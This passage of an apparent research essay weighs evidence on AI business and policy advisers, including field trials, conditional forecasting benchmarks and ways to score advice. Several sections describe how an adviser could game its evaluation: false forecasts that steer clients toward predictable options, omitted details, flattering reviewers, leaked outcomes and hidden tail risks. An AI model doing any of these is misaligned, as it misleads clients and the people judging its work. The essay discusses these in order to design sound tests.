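That explanation is plausible, but the trial did not test it directly. The researchers randomly assigned access to the adviser, not the ability to choose between suggestions, and they looked for explanations after seeing the results. The control group also gives some reason to doubt the explanation. Its stronger owners mentioned discounts and advertising more often than its weaker ones, so these can't be bad moves for every business. An established shop may be able to afford a discount that would ruin a struggling one, so the weaker owners may have lacked money as much as judgment. Word counts also don't show whether an advertisement was well aimed.

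Either way, the same generic suggestion seems to have been more dangerous for some clients than for others. No firm acted on the fashionable advice in the *Harvard Business Review* test, but the Kenyan trial is some evidence that a model's habitual recommendations can harm clients, at least those with little money.

The harm occurred even though the researchers had told users, when introducing the adviser, that it might be wrong and that they should think carefully about which suggestions to follow. David Holtz, one of the researchers, told Columbia Business School that there is some evidence that human coaches can help people use AI advice well. The Indian result makes this more believable, since the plants there changed much more when someone stayed to help. But paying for coaches would take away much of the adviser's main advantage, its low price. Holtz estimates that, once built, the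 adviser cost only a few dollars per participant.

### Guided assistants and ordinary chatbots

Few trials so far have followed AI advice through to a firm's profits. *Beyond Black Boxes* (Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger trial that followed 976 managers only as far as their decisions but compared two kinds of AI. Some managers used a general chatbot, and others used a guided assistant called Aristotle, in which several AI agents help a manager state a theory of why a strategy would create value, then test and refine it. Aristotle is designed to leave the decision to the manager.

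An entry in the AEA RCT Registry, where economists register trials, appears to describe the same experiment. All participants watched a three-minute video about this way of reasoning and then wrote a short strategy for acquiring a company. One group could use ChatGPT, while the control group could use only Google Search.

More experienced managers used AI to write theories that were better and seemed more likely to succeed, without becoming overconfident. Highly educated managers became more overconfident and more complacent about relying on the AI, especially when they used the guided assistant, Aristotle. One possible reason is that Aristotle uses the same method of reasoning the managers had just learned. When an assistant and its user share a method, both may overlook the same problems, and the user may mistake their agreement for independent confirmation.

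According to the paper's online appendix, the researchers measured how confident the managers were and what chance of success the managers gave their own plans, and also had experts and a language model judge the answers. Because nobody acquired a company, a theory counted as "better" if the judges preferred it, even though an acquisition based on it might have lost money.

Csaszar and colleagues describe an experiment by Kanis and others (2026) in which using a language model substantially changed how broadly and deeply people thought about a strategic problem, but did not necessarily make their predictions more accurate, particularly when they had little time. This is disappointing because Heshmati and Csaszar had found in 2024 that MBA students who considered more factors were better at predicting which Kickstarter ventures would succeed. A possible explanation is that students who think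 of many factors by themselves also know how much each one matters, while people who get a longer list from a model may not know which items to ignore.

People must also decide how far to trust an adviser. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) reports an experiment in which people could delegate grammar, travel and image questions to an AI. They delegated more often when they believed the AI was more accurate. As they saw how it performed, they revised their beliefs in the right direction, but only about half as much as they should have under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for learning from evidence. These were small tasks with quick feedback. A manager may wait years to find out whether strategic advice was good, and so may keep trusting or distrusting an adviser based on a first impression.

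### Judging the adviser and the user together

The value of advice depends on what the client does with it, so the best adviser for one client can be the wrong one for another. Suppose an AI adviser gives the coffee-machine firm ten suggestions. Four would each raise profit by 10 and six would each lower it by 10, but the firm has time to carry out only two. A rival adviser offers just two suggestions, each of which would raise profit by 3.

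| Who chooses | Expected gain with ten mixed suggestions | Gain with two safe suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| A manager who picks at random | −4 | 6 |
| A manager who picks a good suggestion 80% of the time | 12 | 6 |

The manager with poor judgment should use the cautious adviser, while the one with good judgment should use the adviser with more ideas. An expert who graded only the written advice would give each adviser a single grade, which would be wrong for one of the managers.

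The same reasoning applies to an adviser whose correct advice nobody follows. In India, written recommendations alone changed much less than recommendations with help, and in Mexico nearly half of the firms turned the consultants down. When a trial compares everyone offered advice with everyone else, advice that is refused or not followed lowers the measured effect. That is appropriate for deciding whether to pay for the service, but the result could understate how sound the advice was.

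A firm with an AI adviser can run a small version of such a trial by choosing at random which branch managers may use the adviser for six months, then comparing their branches' profits with those of the other branches. It should look at experienced and inexperienced managers separately, since an average effect near zero may hide gains for some and losses for others, as it did in Kenya.

### Small firms and short horizons

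The researchers in Kenya followed the businesses for only about two and a half months. A trial that short can make cautious advice look better than it is, because a discount reduces revenue the same day, while a new product may take a year to attract customers. In India, the assisted firms opened more plants than the control firms over the next three years, which a study of a few months could not have detected.

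Waiting longer creates another problem, because AI advisers change quickly. Someone who reads about consultants in 2008 can still hire people who work in much the same way, but GPT-4 is already obsolete. A newer model might ask about a shop's margins before suggesting a discount, or it might argue for the discount more persuasively. The Kenyan result doesn't show which would happen, so researchers would need to repeat the trial with current models, and those might be out of date by the time the results appeared.

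Competition can also distort the comparison. Suppose an AI adviser helps a café win 10 customers from the café next door, which is in the control group. The trial would measure a difference of 20 customers, although the advised café gained only 10 and the two cafés together gained none. Otis and colleagues checked whether participants affected one another and found that such effects did not explain their results, which is plausible for small businesses scattered across Kenya. These effects would be a much greater concern in an industry with five large firms, where a good strategy often works by taking business from the others.

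The largest decisions are also too rare for this method. A Kenyan shopkeeper can try a discount this week and drop it the next, but a company may make one major acquisition in a decade. Even if 600 such companies joined a trial, they would make only about 60 acquisitions a year, in different industries and at different prices, and the results of each might take five years to appear. No comparable group exists for governments in a nuclear crisis, and nobody would agree to choose at random which presidents get advice.

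## How advice on one-off decisions could be validated

Suppose the coffee-machine firm follows its adviser's recommendation to enter the neighbouring country and makes a profit. This doesn't show that the advice was right, because licensing the design might have made more. The firm will never find out, because it took only one of the two options. Field trials avoid this problem by comparing many firms, but a single firm making its only foreign expansion has no comparison group.

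Some one-off decisions are easier to judge because the result of each option can be known afterwards, whichever one was chosen. If a firm is deciding whether to fix the exchange rate for next year's steel purchases, its choice doesn't affect the market rate, so at the end of the year anyone can work out what both options would have cost. *Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026) describes a score that uses what happened to value the recommended action, whether or not the client took it. The score doesn't work when an option's result can be seen only if somebody chooses that option. For example, a firm that enters a market never sees how rivals would have responded if it had granted a licence instead.

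Vague wording makes the problem worse. *Forecasting Tournaments* (2014) points out that people often attach "all else equal" to a prediction about a policy, although all else is never equal outside a laboratory. If the prediction fails, they can say that it nearly came true or that it still will.

### What will happen, and what a choice would change

A client can ask an adviser for three kinds of forecast. An ordinary forecast gives the chance that the economy will be bad next year. A conditional forecast gives that chance if the opposition wins the election. A causal forecast estimates how much an opposition victory would change that chance. The last two are easy to confuse. In Alexander's example, a bad economy brings a party to power and then continues after the election.

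The following invented numbers show how this can mislead. The economy has a 50% chance of being bad on election day. Voters blame the government, so the opposition wins 80% of the time in a bad economy and 20% of the time in a good one. Whoever wins, a bad economy has a 70% chance of still being bad a year later, and a good one has a 20% chance of turning bad.

| Forecast | Chance of a bad economy next year |
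|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% |
| Conditional, if the opposition wins | 60% |
| Conditional, if the government wins | 30% |
| Causal, with the opposition in power whatever the economy | 45% |
| Causal, with the government in power whatever the economy | 45% |

Four-fifths of opposition victories happen in a bad economy, so the chance of a bad economy after an opposition victory is 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 20%, or 60%. The election result doesn't affect the risk, but a voter who sees forecasts of 60% if the opposition wins and 30% otherwise might conclude that the opposition doubles it. Even if the opposition's policies cut the risk by 10 percentage points, the forecasts would be 50% and 30%, and the better party would still look worse. These conditional forecasts are correct, and an investor planning for the day after the election could use them, but they don't help a voter choose between the parties.

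The same confusion affects futarchy, the economist Robin Hanson's proposal to choose policies with conditional prediction markets. The blogger Dynomight argues in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* that such markets estimate what happens when a decision is made, which can differ from what the decision causes. Hanson replies in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw* that prices conditional on random decisions solve the problem. He is right mathematically. If a coin flip decided the election, the opposition would win equally often in good and bad economies, and both conditional forecasts would be 45%. But few people would choose a government or decide on a merger at random.

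Another approach Alexander describes is to add the common causes to the question. A forecaster who considers each economy separately will give 70% for a bad one and 20% for a good one, whoever wins, so the apparent effect of the election disappears. Ten yes-or-no factors make 1,024 combinations, far too many to put to a person, but an AI system could easily forecast them all. The method fails if nobody thinks of the cause that matters, such as a hidden weakness in the banks. FutureSearch already offers a tool, described in *Forecast Conditional Scenarios*, that forecasts the outcome of each option and presents the answer as causal. Alexander knew of no studies of how well forecasting with many factors works.

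### Replaying a game with one change

AI systems now roughly match top forecasters on ordinary questions. But in a test about a year before Alexander's November 2026 article, the Forecasting Research Institute found that they did significantly worse on conditional questions, apparently because they did not fully understand what those questions meant. The experts Alexander consulted expected gradual improvement and were working on a new benchmark that should give a better measure within a few months.

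The institute now uses Freeciv, a free game modelled on Civilization, for causal questions. An earlier IARPA programme on "what if" questions asked hundreds of people to predict outcomes in complex simulations, because nobody can rerun history.

*ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) describes the institute's version. Software plays a game to turn 60 and writes a report on each civilisation's cities, money, technology and conflicts. The researchers copy the saved game, change one thing in the copy, and let the software play on. In one pilot they gave a civilisation 500 gold, and in another they switched its government to a republic. They give a model the report, tell it about the change, and score its forecast against what happens in the changed game.

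All nine models in the pilots forecast the changed game slightly more accurately once they knew about the change. In a separate check, however, the researchers told another model, Claude Opus 4.5, about the switch to a republic, and its Brier score worsened from 0.169 to 0.360. A sham condition left the score almost unchanged, so the model was evidently responding to the content of the change, but it seems to have badly misjudged the effect. Lee and colleagues describe the pilots as demonstrations.

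The result of a single replay also depends a lot on luck. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and colleagues, 2026), a larger study from November, paused eight games at turn 60 and continued each of them 1,000 times with different random numbers. If a civilisation loses its capital in 300 of the 1,000 continuations, the right forecast is 30%, and a model that forecasts 50% gets a penalty of (0.5 − 0.3)², or 0.04.

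The researchers then revealed one fact about the later course of the game and asked again. To find the right answer, they counted only the continuations in which that fact was true. This tests conditional forecasting rather than causal forecasting, because the researchers did not intervene to make the fact true. For example, a civilisation that builds a wonder may already have been richer than its neighbours, so the wonder may not be the cause of its later success.

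When the fact mattered, the models moved their forecasts in the right direction 86% to 94% of the time, but often by the wrong amount. On average, their second forecasts were no better than their first. None of the 24 models beat a simple rule that ignored the fact and used the frequency of similar events in the other games. The rule's average penalty was 0.064, compared with 0.119 for the models.

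None of the models beat the simple rule on ordinary Freeciv questions with uncertain answers either, so this result doesn't show that conditional questions are harder for them. A forecaster who knew the right probability beforehand and ignored the new fact would have had a penalty of only 0.015, so most of the models' error seems to come from their poor first forecasts. The researchers also used the lowest reasoning setting wherever they could, so the results may understate what the best systems can do.

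The November study tested causal questions with a disease simulator. The models read a report on the first 20 days of an outbreak among 5,000 simulated people, then forecast new infections if 25%, 50% or 90% of the population received a vaccine on day 21. All 23 models that answered every question did better than a baseline that ignored the vaccine, and more capable models tended to do better. But on the same outbreaks without a vaccine, only 7 of 24 models beat a textbook epidemic equation that used only the figures in the report. The direction of a vaccine's effect is also obvious. An adviser on market entry has no such equation and may not know whether a lower price will scare off a rival or start a price war.

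Some evidence suggests that forecasting faults found in the game Freeciv also appear outside it. A quarter of outcomes should exceed a forecaster's 75th percentile, the value that the forecaster thinks the outcome has a 75% chance of staying at or below. When models forecast 150 turns ahead in Freeciv, 56% of outcomes exceeded it. In historical American measles data, 82% did at 20 weeks. Freeciv is seriously limited as a test of strategy, though, because its computer players follow fixed rules, whereas a real rival may change its plans after learning about the firm's. Developers can also train a model on Freeciv as much as they like. Lee and colleagues suggest generating new worlds and hiding some of the rules, which would make such training less useful but would not prevent it.

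### How many decisions it takes

Outside a simulator, an evaluator needs many real decisions. Suppose that decisions succeed half the time without advice and 60% of the time with a useful adviser. The evaluator chooses at random which decisions get advice, then compares the success rates. The number needed in each group is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the success rates without and with advice. The 1.96 keeps the chance of a false alarm about a useless adviser to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a useful one. With rates of 50% and 60%, the formula gives 385 decisions in each group, or 770 altogether.

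| What the adviser changes | Decisions needed in each group |
|---|---|
| Success rises from 50% to 70% | about 90 |
| Success rises from 50% to 60% | 385 |
| Success rises from 50% to 55% | about 1,560 |
| Risk of ruin falls from 2% to 1% | about 2,300 |

The 600 companies imagined in the discussion of field trials would together make about 60 major acquisitions a year, so reaching 770 acquisitions would take almost 13 years. If the world's governments faced ten decisions a year about going to war, reaching 770 decisions would take 77 years. The governments would still have to agree to a lottery and agree on what counts as success.

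A client will learn little from watching two advisers for a while. If each advises on ten decisions, there is about a 41% chance that an adviser whose advice has no effect will match or beat one who raises the success rate from 50% to 60%.

An evaluator can judge advice sooner by using an early result. *Can AI Do Strategy?* describes research in which machine-learning models predicted the stock market's reaction to acquisitions better than human decision makers did. The market reacts within days, while a deal's outcome takes years to become clear. But an adviser trained on market reactions could learn to recommend deals that investors like, whether or not those deals turn out well.

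### Breaking advice into checkable forecasts

The coffee-machine firm could ask its adviser what to expect along the way if the advice is right. The adviser might give a 70% chance that 40 shops will stock the machines by June and a 20% chance that the main rival will cut its prices. These forecasts can be scored within months, and an adviser with many clients could soon have hundreds of scored forecasts.

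An adviser can forecast accurately and still give poor advice, for example by overlooking licensing. The forecasts may also have little bearing on the decision. Tetlock said in 2015 that questions in future tournaments should also be judged on whether they could tip an important debate.

An adviser trained to score well could pick questions with near-certain answers. The client can prevent that by choosing the questions. It is harder to stop an adviser from steering the client towards whichever option is more predictable. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) gives an example with two options, one that succeeds 50% of the time and another that succeeds 25% of the time. If the adviser is honest, the client takes the first, and the adviser can expect a Brier score of 0.25. If the adviser claims that the first option has only a 20% chance, the client takes the second, and the adviser's expected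 score improves to 0.19. The false forecast halves the client's chance of success, and nobody will check it because the client never tries the first option.

The Brier score rewards honesty only if the forecast doesn't influence which event gets scored. Hudson cites a proof that this problem has no general solution if the client has one adviser, always takes the option that looks best, and uses a scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike. A client could solve this by sometimes choosing at random, but may be unwilling to risk a terrible option. Paying the adviser a share of the results would also work if the client can put a value on every result.

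Hudson proposes hiring two advisers and scoring each by how much more accurate it is than the other. An adviser then gains nothing by steering the client towards the more predictable option, because that makes both advisers' task easier. If one adviser understates how good the better option is, the other can gain by telling the truth about it. The proof assumes that both advisers know the true probabilities, but two copies of the same model might share a mistake, and then neither would have a reason to correct it.

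Advisers can also mislead by leaving out detail. *Decision-Relevant Predictions* (Hudson, Sosis and Petrov, 2026) gives the example of a firm deciding whether to replace its software.

| | Exceeds target (worth 10) | Meets target (worth 9) | Minor failure (worth 5) | Major failure (worth 0) | Average worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old software | 5% | 65% | 25% | 5% | 7.60 |
| New software | 45% | 30% | 5% | 20% | 7.45 |

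The firm should keep the old software. But it could choose wrongly if the adviser reports only the chance of failure, which is 30% for the old software and 25% for the new. If the firm then assumes that half of all failures are minor, it will value the old software at 7.10 and the new at about 7.83, and switch to the new.

Hudson and colleagues prove that no scoring rule can reliably get a single adviser to include only the details that matter. They propose paying a second adviser for adding a detail that changes the decision, and taking that payment from the first adviser. So far they have tested this on recognising handwritten digits and evaluating computer code, which are very different from strategic decisions. The scheme also starts from a fixed list of options, so neither adviser would earn anything for suggesting a new one, such as licensing the firm's design.

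### Testing a model on past decisions

A researcher could give a model the papers a board had before a merger ten years ago, hide what happened next, and ask for a recommendation. Forecasting researchers already do something similar. Epoch AI's *BTF-3* describes a benchmark in which AI systems use a frozen copy of the web to research questions whose answers are already known. The researcher would get results at once and could include hundreds of decisions in a test.

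History still shows only the outcome of the option somebody chose. If a model advises against a merger that later fails, the advice looks sound, but the firm might have done even worse alone. Contested takeovers help somewhat, because when two similar firms bid for the same target to the end, the loser's later results suggest how the winner would have done without the acquisition.

People also tend to write about decisions that ended dramatically. A model could learn that mergers in business-school cases usually go wrong, and score well by opposing every merger.

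The simplest way to cheat on a test of past decisions is to know how they turned out. Lee and colleagues warn that evaluators can't rely on developers' stated training dates when developers are competing, and that searches restricted to earlier dates can still return later information. *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents* used only models whose training data ended before October 2025. Changing the names in a case may not stop a model from recognizing a famous merger. Very recent decisions are the safest test material, but most of their results aren't known yet.

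### Blind review of the reasoning

Experts can judge advice before anyone knows the result by assessing its reasoning. They read recommendations from people and models on the same case, without knowing who wrote which, and might notice a missing option or an assumption that makes no sense. *Can AI Do Strategy?* suggests studying, among other things, the range of options an adviser considers and how sound its analogies are.

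The essay describes an experiment in which people and eight language models looked for analogies to business problems. People often overlooked good analogies but rarely misused one. The models missed few of them but often added others that were coherent but misleading. Reviewers would have to read carefully, because the models' longer list might impress someone in a hurry.

Blind review also misses any mistake the reviewers share. In 2002, a panel of intelligence analysts would probably have approved a well-argued report that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. Experts also often disagree, as the investors who scored startup plans did, so an adviser's score may depend heavily on who is on the panel.

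A model trained on reviewers' marks will write what reviewers like, perhaps a fashionable recommendation in a confident tone with a paragraph about risks. The evaluator can check the reviewers by including a few recommendations that contain a serious, deliberate error, such as counting the same savings twice. If half the reviewers miss the error, high marks from that panel are weak evidence that the advice is good.

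### Small decisions before large ones

A retailer with 800 shops can test an adviser much faster than a firm planning a merger can. It could use the branch-manager trial described earlier to test pricing advice, with 400 shops in each group. If the adviser does well, the retailer could let it advise on opening new shops, and then on whether to enter another country.

*Can AI Do Strategy?* proposes a similar progression, modelled on the career of a human strategist. The AI system first gathers information, then suggests options, then makes repeated decisions within set limits, and finally takes on work like a chief executive's. How far it gets depends on whether feedback is frequent, possible losses are limited, the objective is clear, and somebody is accountable.

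Success in advising on prices may not carry over to mergers. Rivals may ignore a discount in a few shops but respond fiercely to a national price cut, so a small trial could miss their response, which is the most important part of the problem.

An adviser could also do well in a trial by taking risks that rarely go wrong. Suppose it recommends gambles that bring in slightly more money 99 times out of 100 and cause a huge loss the other time. It has a 37% chance of avoiding a huge loss over 100 decisions. If a retailer tried 20 such advisers, about seven would finish without one, and the retailer might promote one of those seven to larger decisions. Choosing advisers by their average results over short trials would favour this behaviour, even if no developer intended it. The retailer should also ask how much money each recommendation could lose.

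### Would anyone use the forecasts?

*Can AI Do Strategy?* argues that organisations will hand strategic work to AI first where they can best measure its performance, even if deeper reasoning is needed elsewhere. It cites the precedent of financial trading, where competition quickly pushed firms to hand decisions to machines once machines did better on an agreed measure. If strategy follows the same path, better tests could matter as much as better models. The essay acknowledges that feedback is slower and the goal less clear in strategy than in trading. It also cites Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure when people make it their target.

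JamesN, a former senior policy adviser at the British Treasury, doubts that more accurate forecasts would change many decisions in government. He argued in April 2026 that if an official put a bare percentage in a minister's briefing, the minister's office would probably send it back as too technical. A minister who did see it might not know what to do with it, and he says some ministers he worked with couldn't read a graph properly. In his experience, senior officials often don't know which risks to look at, so they need help finding the right question more than they need a precise answer to a question someone else chose.

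He still thinks numbers are useful, mainly because they expose disagreement. Two officials who both call an outcome "likely" may discover their estimates are 40 percentage points apart, and then have to explain why. His account is only one person's experience, and he has an interest in what funders support because he runs an organisation that offers forecasting workshops. But his experience fits the interviews by Samotin and colleagues, in which more than half of the national security professionals said the intended users lacked interest in probabilities.

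*Forecasting is way overrated and we should stop funding it* goes further, estimating that funders in the effective altruism movement, which tries to direct money where it does the most good, have spent nearly $100 million on forecasting without concrete gains. The sample-size calculation weakens this argument somewhat, because nobody would have been able to tell if forecasts had raised the success rate of government decisions from 50% to 55%. But anyone could defend a programme that achieved nothing in the same way, so the funders have reason to ask for evidence that officials at least use the forecasts.

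The trading precedent applies better to firms than to ministries, because a trading firm that ignores a better method loses money to its rivals, while a minister may face no consequences for ignoring a good forecast. Ministers also have a reasonable excuse, since most published forecasts cover only what will probably happen, and a minister choosing between two policies needs to know what each would change. Nobody has a reliable way to score forecasts of a policy's effects in the real world.

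JamesN's *Bridging the Gap on AI Safety Policy* describes a competition that tried to make forecasts easier for officials to use. Entrants received a four-page template for a policy brief and forecasts on five AI scenarios. The brief's intended reader was an official with 15 minutes to read it and 48 hours to make a recommendation.

A ministry could test this idea on its own briefs by choosing at random which ones include a forecast for each option, then recording how often the minister asks for another option or rejects the one officials recommend. A large ministry might collect 770 briefs in a year or two. It could then tell whether ministers respond to forecasts, but would have to wait longer to find out whether their decisions improved.
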